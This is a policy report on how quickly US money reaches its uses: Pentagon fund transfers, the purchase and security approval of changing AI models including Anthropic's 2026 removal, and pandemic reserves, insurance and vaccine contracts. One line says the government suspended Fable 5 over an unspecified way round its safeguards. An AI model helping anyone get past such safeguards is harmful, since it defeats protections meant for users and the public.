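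The statement called changes to the structure "premature" until the Pentagon had "addressed persistent internal delays". The approval chain for large transfers supports this. Eleven of its 12 signatures come from within the Pentagon, which could remove most of them without a new law. The Pentagon also fails to spend much of the money it gets. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman who wanted to use such money, told a 2024 hearing that the Pentagon had returned $11 billion to the Treasury, and that by some estimates the loss over a decade was $125 billion. In June 2026 Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected that the Pentagon was asking for more while holding over $100 billion in unspent funds (Jewish Insider, 2026).

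The appropriators' strongest grievance is over the wall on the Mexican border. In 2019 the Pentagon used its transfer powers to move $2.5 billion towards the wall, although House committees objected. Custom required their consent, but it has little legal force, so the committees could not overrule the Pentagon. They could write tighter budgets and refuse new powers. In its report on the fiscal 2021 bill, the House Appropriations Committee was still citing the wall as evidence of the Pentagon's poor priorities.

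Recent decisions by the Pentagon and the administration have not helped. The Pentagon put ordinary items such as barracks improvements into the classified version of its spending plan for the 2025 reconciliation money, and did not publish the unclassified version. For fiscal 2027 the administration split its $1.5 trillion request, seeking $350 billion through another reconciliation bill, which gives the appropriations committees much less say. House appropriators called the split "risky and uncoordinated", according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Republicans as well as Democrats have made these complaints, so party rivalry does not explain them.

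### The reformers' reply

Reformers answer that the existing powers have shrunk. As a share of total Pentagon spending, the research threshold fell by half between 1963 and 2018, and Congress has since cut some thresholds in dollar terms too. The ceiling on transfers has also fallen as a share of the budget since 2017. Reformers argue that raising the thresholds to their old proportions would restore a freedom that Congress once thought safe, and the commission argued that this would not reduce oversight.

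They add that the appropriators' own rules cause some of the waste. One-year money leads to a rush to spend in September, and the threat of a cut discourages managers from giving up money they don't need. Managers also face a trade-off in the detailed justifications that go to Congress with the budget. A precise description protects the request from cuts but commits the manager to that plan, while a vague one leaves room to adapt but risks a cut for poor justification.

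Miles and Lapadula largely agree with the appropriators about internal delay. They would let the services send their own reprogramming notices to Congress, and let portfolio heads move money up to a set limit without going through the defence secretary's office, except in major programmes. They cite APFIT as an example of how to rebuild trust. Its officials tell the committees which projects they have chosen before announcing them, and legislators have responded by giving it far more money than the department requested.

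The appropriators are right that the Pentagon should act first. It can shorten its own approval chain now, which would show how much of the four to six months comes from its own process and give the committees a reason to relent. The reformers are right about the thresholds, because a fixed dollar limit gets tighter every year as budgets grow, without a vote. Neither change would do much for a new AI programme, because below-threshold money cannot start one and a larger transfer needs another account with money to spare.

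### The AI directives of June 2026

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, after the Pentagon had drawn up its fiscal 2027 request. The department had no money set aside for the war, so it paid for it from operating accounts. By May the war had cost about $29 billion, and military leaders were warning of cuts to training (Washington Examiner, *Military leaders say Iran war costs could lead to cuts*, 2026).

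On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing the government to adopt AI rapidly and strengthen its cyber defences. Three days later, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, he directed every national security body to speed up its adoption. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that military commands buy most of their AI software with operation and maintenance (O&M) money, which the war had drained. Training and flight hours compete for the same funds, and the Navy was already cutting both. Lackey is chief operating officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to these commands, as the article discloses.

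The White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in supplemental funding on 24 June, 16 weeks after the chair of the House Appropriations Committee said the Pentagon was preparing a request (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Seek More Funding After Iran Strikes, Cole Says*, 2026). *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, breaks down the request line by line. The Pentagon would get $67.1 billion, including $21 billion for munitions and $17.3 billion for operations. The rest includes $11.1 billion for agriculture and $1 billion to renovate New York's Penn Station.

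No line was specifically for AI software, and the nearest, $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", gave no details. Lackey concedes that supplementals rarely name software and that general relief for operating accounts might pay for it anyway, but expects commanders to spend the money on flight hours and maintenance first. That fear is reasonable, regardless of who would benefit from a named line. However, supplemental money is among the least flexible because its purposes are fixed, so a line written around the AI products available in June could be a poor fit for those on sale when the money arrives.

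Lackey also suggested two routes that needed no new law. OMB could direct some of the unspent reconciliation money to AI software, or the Pentagon could reprogramme funds before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. The article appeared on 9 July, less than 12 weeks before that deadline, so a large transfer taking the usual four to six months would have been too late. The administration had sent Congress a separate $4.3 billion reprogramming request, mostly for Army personnel and operations. If all of it counted towards the $6 billion ceiling, less than $2 billion was left for everything else that year.

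The supplemental soon became part of the argument over the war. Most members of Congress had opposed further military action by the time the request arrived, according to ABC News' *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war*. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee refused to back the war money, saying the administration had not answered basic questions about the war. The Senate held a hearing in July.

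The stopgap that Congress passed on 1 September, which runs to 11 December, held the Pentagon to the $838.5 billion base. That was 44% less than the department had requested, and Hadley notes that such laws typically bar new programmes. It was the 38th time in 50 years that the department had begun a fiscal year on temporary funding. The stopgap also left out money from the 2025 reconciliation law, which had funded nearly all of the F-15EX fighter's 2026 purchases. The F-15EX therefore began the new fiscal year with $115 million against a request of $2.65 billion. Out-of-cycle money can pay for a fast start, but a stopgap based on the regular budget does not continue that money.

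The June request had apparently still not passed by early December, although the fiscal year it was meant for had ended on 30 September. *Pentagon Funding Crisis Gives Democrats Leverage To Kill Iran War Spending* (Prior, 2026) reports that in late November Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, described talks on trading "some supplemental funding" for a ban on money for the war. *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CNN report that on 6 December the two sides were discussing tens of billions of dollars for the Pentagon in return for limits on operations in Iran.

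The administration is also seeking exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes in the next stopgap. The ones Rosenberg (2026) describes in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* are mainly missiles, counter-drone systems, submarines and a new battleship. Hegseth named AI as one purpose of the full $1.5 trillion request in a speech on 5 December, reported in Al-Monitor's *US defense chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026). If the talks fail, one fallback is to extend existing funding levels again, according to Prior. The bar on new programmes would normally continue too, so a command that wanted to start an AI programme after the June directives would have to keep waiting.

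## Buying and approving AI models that keep changing

A military command that has the money for an AI model still needs a signed contract and a security approval before it can use the model. It may have to repeat either step for a new version.

### From a need to a working model

A purchase begins with a requirement, a written statement of what the buyer needs. If officials name a particular model, the requirement will probably be out of date before the contract starts. Describing a task, such as summarising supply reports to a stated accuracy, is safer. Nobody routinely measures how long it takes to prepare the requirement, because the government officially measures time only from the solicitation, the formal invitation to bid.

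In 2018, GAO reviewed 129 weapons-related contracts and found that the time from solicitation to award, when the government signs with a winner, ranged from under a month to more than four years. Weapons contracts are a poor guide to buying software. For prototypes of commercial technology, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit aims to sign within 60 to 90 days.

The buyer also needs an authority to operate (ATO), in which a senior official formally accepts the risk of running a system on a particular network. Security staff judge how much harm a breach would do, choose and install protections to match, and have an assessor test them. The official then decides based on the results. An ATO typically lasts up to three years, but a significant change to the system can reopen the decision. This process suits a system that changes little, such as payroll, better than an AI service whose supplier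 replaces the model every few months.

The Pentagon's adoption of ChatGPT shows how long security work can take. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using AI on unclassified work. In June an OpenAI official expected a launch in early July, but the service opened on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI had held a Pentagon agreement since June 2025, so building and testing probably took up most of those months. A former defence official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds a separate environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

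Organisations can roll out an approved chat tool quickly. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had 500,000 users within a week. On classified networks, a model has to work with intelligence and planning software, and each connection adds work.

### Contracts that let the product change

An ordinary contract specifies a product, and a change beyond the contract's original scope requires a new competition. Several arrangements give the buyer more flexibility, and an agency can combine them.

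| Arrangement | How the product can change | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreement | The two sides rewrite the work as they learn, outside most purchasing rules | Standard cost and audit rules, and most rivals' chance to challenge the award |
| Commercial solutions opening | The buyer describes a problem and companies propose any product that might solve it | Like-for-like comparison of bids |
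| Indefinite-quantity contract | The buyer orders what it needs, when it needs it, up to a ceiling | Bids from companies outside the contract |
| Usage-based pricing | The buyer moves work between models and pays for what it uses | A predictable bill |
| Model-swap clause | The supplier replaces the model with a newer one | Certainty that the tested product is the one in use |

Congress lets the Pentagon use other transaction agreements for prototypes, partly to attract companies that would not accept the usual paperwork. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the project succeeded, it can move to full production without holding another. OpenAI's June 2025 agreement was one of these, with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million at signing, so it could stop cheaply if the work was poor.

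This approach is weakest when a buyer moves from a small trial to a large purchase. After a cloud-computing prototype, the Army gave REAN Cloud a production agreement worth up to $950 million without a new competition. Oracle, a rival, protested, and the Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) still upheld the protest in 2018, because the original agreement had not provided for follow-on production and the prototype was not complete. In 2025, GAO reported that the Pentagon's contract data were too poor to assess how well these agreements were working.

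Most of the competition for an indefinite-quantity contract happens at the start. A five-year contract signed in 2024 could shut out the best supplier of 2026 unless the agency reopens it to newcomers. The Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide catalogue of suppliers with agreed prices and terms, avoids much of this problem because companies can apply to join at any time.

Usage-based pricing makes it easy to move work from one model to another, but a federal manager still needs a hard cap on the bill to stay within the Antideficiency Act. A clause that lets the supplier replace the model also needs limits, because otherwise the supplier could make the buyer's test results out of date at any time. The buyer can ask for notice of each change, access to the old version for a few months and the right to rerun its acceptance tests.

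### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to agree a schedule with AI suppliers for getting their newest models "deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026; this is the administration's name for the Defense Department). Officials must treat deployment within 30 days as "a primary procurement criterion" when they buy models in future.

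Hegseth's memo does not define "deployed", so a preview for a small group of testers might count. It sets no penalty for missing the date, and it names benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a second primary criterion without ranking the two. It also makes no exception for classified networks, where approval is hardest.

Thirty days is too short for a review that starts on release day, so suppliers would have to give testers the model beforehand and keep the military version close to the commercial one. Security officials would have to approve the platform once, then test only what changed with each new model. The memo partly supports this approach by calling for rapid "ATO reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's security approval instead of repeating the work. It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. But a problem that arises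 at a random time would wait two weeks on average for a monthly board, about half the time allowed.

Public evidence suggests the Pentagon has missed the target. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil in April, eight weeks after commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Defence users had been trying a preview for several weeks, so the gap is shorter if a preview counts as "deployed". ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil with GPT-5.4 Terra, when OpenAI's latest model was already GPT-5.6 Terra. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that a person familiar with OpenAI's work promised the newer model "soon". xAI's Grok arrived on the same day as ChatGPT, more than eight months after the Pentagon signed an agreement for it.

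Gemini's eight weeks are the fairer test, because ChatGPT and Grok were going through their first approval. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, attributed Google's speed to a design that uses software to separate government users within its commercial cloud. Dahut said rivals that use physically separate data centres take longer to win approval. Google has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is right, the 30-day criterion favours suppliers with that kind of cloud, whatever the quality of their models.

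The memo also gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the language could conflict with their usual safety restrictions and might push some to build separate military products. A separate product would make the 30-day target harder to meet.

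### When a supplier disappears

The Pentagon soon lost a supplier over its "any lawful use" demand. Anthropic's Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified work, but the company refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase out existing systems (Taft, *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, 2026). On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using the company's products after the phase-out.

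After the ban, the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, also said it would remove Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, its shared purchasing catalogue, and from USAi, its AI service for agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). A shared catalogue saves each agency from negotiating alone, but it also lets one decision cut off a supplier for all of them.

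Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that the leadership was shocked to be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping models was simple. The slow work was getting the replacement through security review, rebuilding whatever depended on Claude and retraining people. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that users learn a model's typical mistakes and may keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model makes different ones.

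Reuters interviews carried by Air Force Times (2026) add detail on the costs:

- Palantir's Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.
- Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.
- Contractors had to assess their reliance on Anthropic, report it and start winding it down.
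- Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

Some officials stalled, betting that the Pentagon and Anthropic would settle, but the Pentagon went ahead with replacements. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Trump's order, and on 1 May the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies, including Google and SpaceX, according to Martin (2026) in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. As of 11 September, the Pentagon expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude after missing an end-August target, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

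The switch therefore took about seven months, roughly half of Saunders's estimate. But it had the defence secretary's full backing, and Claude was still running for much of that time, neither of which an ordinary agency could count on.

Waiting for the courts would also have been risky. In late August a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic illegal, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The cases concerned separate designations under different laws, so a buyer who relied on the first ruling would have had to start moving off Anthropic's models again a month later.

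Customers had no time to prepare for the June withdrawal. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way round the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5, and argued that other public models could do the same things. After Anthropic added safeguards, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

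Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so customers could switch to one without a new contract if they had kept their prompts and tests working on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of people using AI tools. Federal buyers, at least, are unlikely to receive compensation, because the standard government contract for commercial products excuses a supplier when an act of government prevents delivery.

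A backup supplier works like insurance. Suppose losing its AI model costs an agency $300,000 a month, and approving a replacement takes six months, while switching to an approved backup takes one. The backup then saves $1.5 million each time the agency loses its supplier. If keeping it ready costs $480,000 a year for licences, testing and training, it pays for itself when the chance of losing the main supplier exceeds 32% a year. Few buyers would have put the risk that high before 2026. Giving the backup some routine work lowers the cost, since staff stay in practice and the licences get used. On these figures, a 19-day outage like June's would cost only about $190,000, but nobody knew on 12 June how long it would last.

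Portable design lowers the cost of switching suppliers. In a January memo, Hegseth ordered programme managers to insist on modular systems with documented connections, so that another company can replace a part without the original contractor's help. For an AI system, the buyer should also own the prompts, the test questions and the records of past errors, because it needs them to judge a replacement.

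### How much approval is enough

Hegseth argues that in a military race "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a model may not behave as its users intend. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, time horizons grow about 1.2-fold in 30 days, 1.4-fold in eight weeks and more than threefold in the seven months that ChatGPT took. Useful work grows less than time horizons do, so the real loss from waiting is smaller. Still, the comparison suggests that cutting the wait for updates from eight weeks to four matters much less than shortening the first approval of a new supplier, which the 30-day rule does not directly address. Quicker first approvals would also have made Claude easier to replace.

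Long reviews carry a security cost of their own, because staff who can't get an approved tool may use an unapproved one.

GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, which left each service to work out its own. The same year, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials who authorised the services' systems on commercial clouds had not reviewed all the required risk documents, although the clouds themselves had central approval. This is a direct warning about ATO reciprocity, which saves time safely only if someone in the second office reads the first office's evidence.

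An approval can also end up covering far more than officials expected. By April, GenAI.mil users had built more than 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and these could work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Many of the users who built them had little coding experience. A security team can't examine 100,000 agents as thoroughly as one portal, so it has to limit what any agent can access and monitor what the agents do.

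Mistakes also matter more in some uses than in others. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, and a mistake in a draft travel form is easy to fix. For such work it makes sense to release a new model to volunteers first, keep the old one available and switch back if errors rise. Google's preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to this. For Maven, where an error could put the wrong building on a target list, a new model should first run alongside the old one on past cases, even if that takes much longer than 30 days.

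## Emergency money in pandemics

Public money can move fast in an epidemic, when few people dispute the need for it. Governments cannot foresee a particular outbreak when they set annual budgets, so they and donors have found other ways to pay. Legislators pass extra appropriations after an outbreak or set up reserves beforehand, donors buy insurance that pays out by formula, and health departments order vaccines that do not exist yet.

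### Asking Congress for more

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 1 February 2016 over Zika, a mosquito-borne virus linked to severe birth defects. On 22 February, the Obama administration asked Congress for $1.89 billion. The President signed a law providing $1.1 billion on 29 September, 220 days after the request.

Officials covered the gap with money meant for other things. On 6 April they redirected $589 million, including $510 million from funds for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, got $222 million for testing, mosquito control and tracking infected pregnant women. According to GAO, $215 million of the Ebola money went to Zika work abroad. In August the health department took another $81 million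 from its own accounts to keep vaccine research going, including $47 million from agencies that deal with family services, public health insurance and mental health.

These transfers weakened the case for new money, because some members of Congress objected that officials had not yet committed much of the April sum. The two chambers also disagreed about how to pay. The House offered $622 million, taken from other funds and expiring on 30 September, while the Senate offered $1.1 billion as emergency spending. In June negotiators settled on the Senate's figure but added cuts to President Obama's health insurance law and a condition that could have kept some money from clinics affiliated with Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions as well as contraception. The Senate blocked this version in June, July and September. Congress finally approved the money in a stopgap law that it had to pass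 before the fiscal year ended.

COVID-19 money moved much faster. On 24 February 2020 the Trump administration asked for $1.25 billion in new funds. The President signed a law providing about $8.3 billion on 6 March, 11 days later, after votes of 415 to 2 in the House and 96 to 1 in the Senate. By 11 March, CDC had announced $605 million in awards, nearly all of it for state and local health departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2020 (P.L. 116-123)* explains that Congress had told CDC to give each department that already received a preparedness grant 90% of its 2019 amount, so nobody had to design a programme or judge applications.

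Fear explains much of the difference. By early March 2020 the coronavirus was spreading in several US states, while Zika had spread locally mainly in Puerto Rico and other territories when Congress first debated it. The terms of the COVID-19 bill also helped. It counted as emergency spending, so Congress didn't have to agree on cuts elsewhere, and a clause settled the question of vaccine prices by letting the health secretary act on affordability only if this did not delay development. The administration had wanted to take about half of its $2.5 billion plan from existing funds, including money for Ebola. Congress avoided a repeat of the Zika argument by providing about six times the new money requested.

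| Outbreak | First money announced from existing funds | Request to Congress | Law signed | Days from request to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | March 2014 | 5 November 2014, $6.2 billion | 16 December 2014, $5.4 billion | 41 |
| Zika | 6 April 2016 | 22 February 2016, $1.89 billion | 29 September 2016, $1.1 billion | 220 |
| COVID-19 | 25 January 2020 | 24 February 2020, $1.25 billion | 6 March 2020, $8.3 billion | 11 |
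| Ebola, Congo | 19 May 2026 | 24 June 2026, $1.4 billion | None by late July 2026 | – |

A government can take longer to request emergency money than its legislature takes to approve it. In 2014 the White House asked for money 229 days after laboratories confirmed the first Ebola cases in Guinea, and Congress then took 41 days to act. In *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time*, Michaud and Kates (2026) found that the first US money and staff moved within days in 2014, 2018 and 2026, but the early sums were small. The United States provided $21 million in the first six months of the West African epidemic.

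The response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak started faster. The State Department announced $23 million four days after laboratories confirmed the first cases, and the US pledge had reached $375 million by 19 June. The White House's larger request included money for a quarantine centre in Kenya for exposed Americans, according to *Exclusive-Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress* (Hunnicutt, 2026). But that request went to Congress in the same package as the Iran war money, which had apparently still not passed by early December. Joining a larger bill had rescued the Zika money in 2016, but this time it tied the Ebola money to an argument about a war. Confirmed cases meanwhile rose from 875 in mid-June to 5,794 by 26 August, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

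Other donors were slow to release the money they had pledged. WHO and its African partner agency, Africa CDC, sought $518 million for a six-month response (WHO, 2026). By 18 June donors had pledged $910 million but released less than $90 million, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026).

### Reserves

A reserve avoids the wait for a vote if it already holds money and someone has the power to release it. The three funds below handle funding and release differently.

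| Fund | Size | Release rule | Time to first payment | How it refills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund | $541.3 million uncommitted in March 2026 | Health secretary declares an emergency, or finds that a serious one may be imminent | $105 million for COVID-19 on 25 January 2020, before the official emergency | Yearly deposits and supplementals |
| WHO Contingency Fund for Emergencies | Target of $100 million | Senior WHO officials decide | Up to $500,000 within 24 hours | Voluntary donations |
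| UK Contingencies Fund | 2% of the previous year's approved spending, raised to 50% for 2020–21 | Treasury approves urgent spending that Parliament has not yet voted on | No fixed time, but no vote needed | Departments repay advances once Parliament votes the money |

The American rule allows officials to act on a probable emergency, and in January 2020 they did so a month before the White House asked Congress for money. The $105 million they made available was more than three-quarters of what Congress had put into the fund by then. It could pay for early testing and surveillance, but not for a national response.

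Congress has put $875 million into the fund since 2018, including $600 million from two COVID-19 laws in March 2020. The regular deposit has been only $25 million a year since fiscal 2024, as the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) shows. The administration requested nothing for fiscal 2027, according to CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table*. The fund still has more than half a billion dollars unspent, so skipping one deposit would do little harm, but skipping many could leave it nearly empty, like the older Public Health Emergency Fund, which has had no appropriation for years and holds $56,508.

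WHO's member states created an emergency fund in 2015, after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa. In May 2018 WHO released $1 million from it as soon as Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak. Donations fell well short of the target in the fund's early years, and WHO still has to appeal to donors to pay for anything beyond the first phase of a response.

A British government department that needs money urgently can borrow from the country's fund, then repay the advance after Parliament approves the spending. In March 2020 Parliament raised the fund's ceiling from about £11 billion to £266 billion in a bill that passed both houses in two days. The Treasury could then pay for hospital supplies and wage support without waiting for the normal votes, but MPs had approved a ceiling worth half a year's ordinary spending before they knew how the money would be spent. A second law set the ceiling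 for the following year at 12% of the previous year's authorised spending.

#### How much to hold

A reserve that is too small leaves a gap in the first weeks of an outbreak, while one that is too large ties up money that other services could use. Francis Edgeworth, an economist, worked out in 1888 how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals, and the same reasoning applies here. Let Cu be the loss from each dollar the reserve is short, Co the cost of each dollar that sits idle, and F(R) the probability that the year's need is no more than R. Adding a dollar to a reserve of size R wastes Co with probability F(R) and saves Cu with probability 1 − F(R). The reserve is the right size when these are equal:

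Co × F(R) = Cu × (1 − F(R)), so F(R) = Cu/(Cu + Co)

Suppose a health ministry expects to need no emergency money in 70% of years, $50 million in 15%, $150 million in 8%, $400 million in 5% and $2 billion in 2%. Each dollar it lacks early in an outbreak costs $1.80 in later illness and treatment. Each unused dollar in the reserve costs 20 cents a year, because other services go without it. The formula gives 1.80/(1.80 + 0.20) = 0.9, so the ministry should hold the smallest reserve that covers the need in at least 90% of years, which is $150 million.

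| Reserve | Share of years covered | Expected cost of idle money | Expected cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | $0 | $143.1 million | $143.1 million |
| $50 million | 85% | $7.0 million | $116.1 million | $123.1 million |
| $150 million | 93% | $24.0 million | $89.1 million | $113.1 million |
| $400 million | 98% | $70.5 million | $57.6 million | $128.1 million |

Even the best reserve falls short in 7% of years, including the disaster years, so it needs a supplemental appropriation behind it. The right size for the reserve depends on how quickly that money arrives. Cu is low if legislators can act in 11 days, because a shortage that brief costs little, but it is much higher if they may take 220 days. At $5 per missing dollar, the rule gives 96% coverage and a reserve of $400 million.

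The rule's weak point is its list of probabilities. Outbreaks are so rare that a ministry has to guess the chance of the worst ones, and a small change in that guess can shift the result by hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule is still useful for checking whether a proposed reserve makes sense, because officials who use it have to state how bad they think a shortage would be.

The United States has also had an unplanned reserve. Much of the $5.4 billion that Congress approved for the Ebola response in December 2014 stayed available for years. It paid for the early Zika response and then for part of the US response to the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in Congo, for which the White House did not need to request supplemental funding.

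### Insurance that pays by formula

The World Bank tried to remove both legislators and donors from the decision to release emergency money. In mid-2017 its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) began offering insurance to the world's poorest countries. The Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that work in a similar way. The bonds paid high interest, 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate for the riskier ones, but investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. Donor governments, mainly Japan and Germany, paid the premiums.

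For Ebola and related viruses, the insurance paid only if:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- at least 250 people had died in the countries it covered
- a second country had recorded at least 20 of the deaths
- cases were still growing.

The payment was $45 million at 250 deaths, $90 million at 750 and $150 million at 2,500.

The Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed 2,287 people, enough to meet the death threshold for a $90 million payout from the PEF's insurance. But the insurance paid nothing because too few people died across the border in Uganda. The PEF also had a separate cash account that officials could use at their discretion, and they sent Congo about $61 million from it for its Ebola outbreaks.

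This is an example of basis risk, the risk that an event does damage but the formula does not pay, or that the formula pays although little damage has occurred. The second-country rule existed because the PEF was meant for outbreaks that cross borders, and covering local ones would have raised the premiums. But Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemic risk at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that waiting for people to die defeated the purpose of early finance.

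COVID-19 met the tests for deaths and spread by late March 2020, and the 12-week wait ended at about the same time. The Bank's outside analysts still had to confirm that cases were growing fast enough in poorer countries, which they did on 17 April, 108 days after China reported the first cases to WHO and six weeks after the US supplemental became law. The insurance then paid its maximum for a coronavirus, about $196 million, which the Bank divided among 64 countries, roughly $3 million each.

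Donors had paid roughly $100 million in premiums over three years, so they did not lose money on the insurance. It failed mainly because it paid out too slowly and too little. The bonds expired in July 2020, the Bank dropped plans for a second issue, and the facility closed in April 2021.

Its successor, the Pandemic Fund, relies on a board's judgement. The board held an extraordinary meeting on the 2026 Ebola outbreak and made up to $220.6 million in grants available, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). It announced this by 2 June, 16 days after WHO declared an international emergency and well before the PEF's 12 weeks would have passed. A board can respond to an outbreak that no formula anticipated, but it can also delay or favour some countries over others.

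### Paying for vaccines before they worked

Vaccine makers usually wait until a vaccine has passed its trials before building a factory for it, because most candidates fail. On 15 May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to run trials and build factories at the same time. Trials still had to show that each vaccine was safe and effective. The government took the financial risk of paying for millions of doses that might prove useless.

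Officials chose three vaccine technologies and backed two companies in each. The table gives the main purchase agreement with each company, leaving out some earlier development grants.

| Company | Agreement in 2020 | Maximum sum | US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 21 May | $1.2 billion | Never |
| Novavax | 7 July | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Pfizer | 22 July | $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
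| Sanofi and GSK | 31 July | $2.1 billion | Never |
| Johnson & Johnson | 5 August | About $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
| Moderna | 11 August | About $1.5 billion | 18 December 2020 |

Agreements worth up to $4.9 billion therefore went to vaccines that came late or were never authorised in the United States. Buying only the vaccines that succeeded would have cost less, but nobody knew in July which ones those would be. If each of the six had an independent 40% chance of being ready by winter, the chance that at least one would be ready was 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. The true chance was lower, because all six targeted the same protein on the virus and would have failed together if that target had been wrong.

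The agreements divided the risk differently. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the government owed it money only for authorised doses. Moderna received public money for development as well as for doses. An advance purchase like Pfizer's suits a company with plenty of cash, but a smaller company may need money up front to develop the vaccine.

Some delays and expensive failures occurred despite early manufacturing. GAO found that by 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they owed by the end of March. The government had reserved space at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore factory under a $628 million order, but in early 2021 workers there contaminated a batch large enough for about 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses. Congressional investigators later estimated that the plant's quality problems had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth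 of vaccine.

### What speed cost

The worst losses came in programmes that paid businesses and households directly. The Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small firms loans they often did not have to repay, opened on 3 April 2020, a week after the law that created it was signed. It used up its first $349 billion in 13 days. Lenders relied largely on what applicants declared about themselves.

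In June 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme, estimated that more than $200 billion had gone to potentially fraudulent applicants, at least 17% of the money in this programme and a related emergency loan scheme. The agency's managers put likely fraud at about $36 billion. The estimates differ partly over whether to count suspicious loans that no one has investigated. GAO estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11% to 15%.

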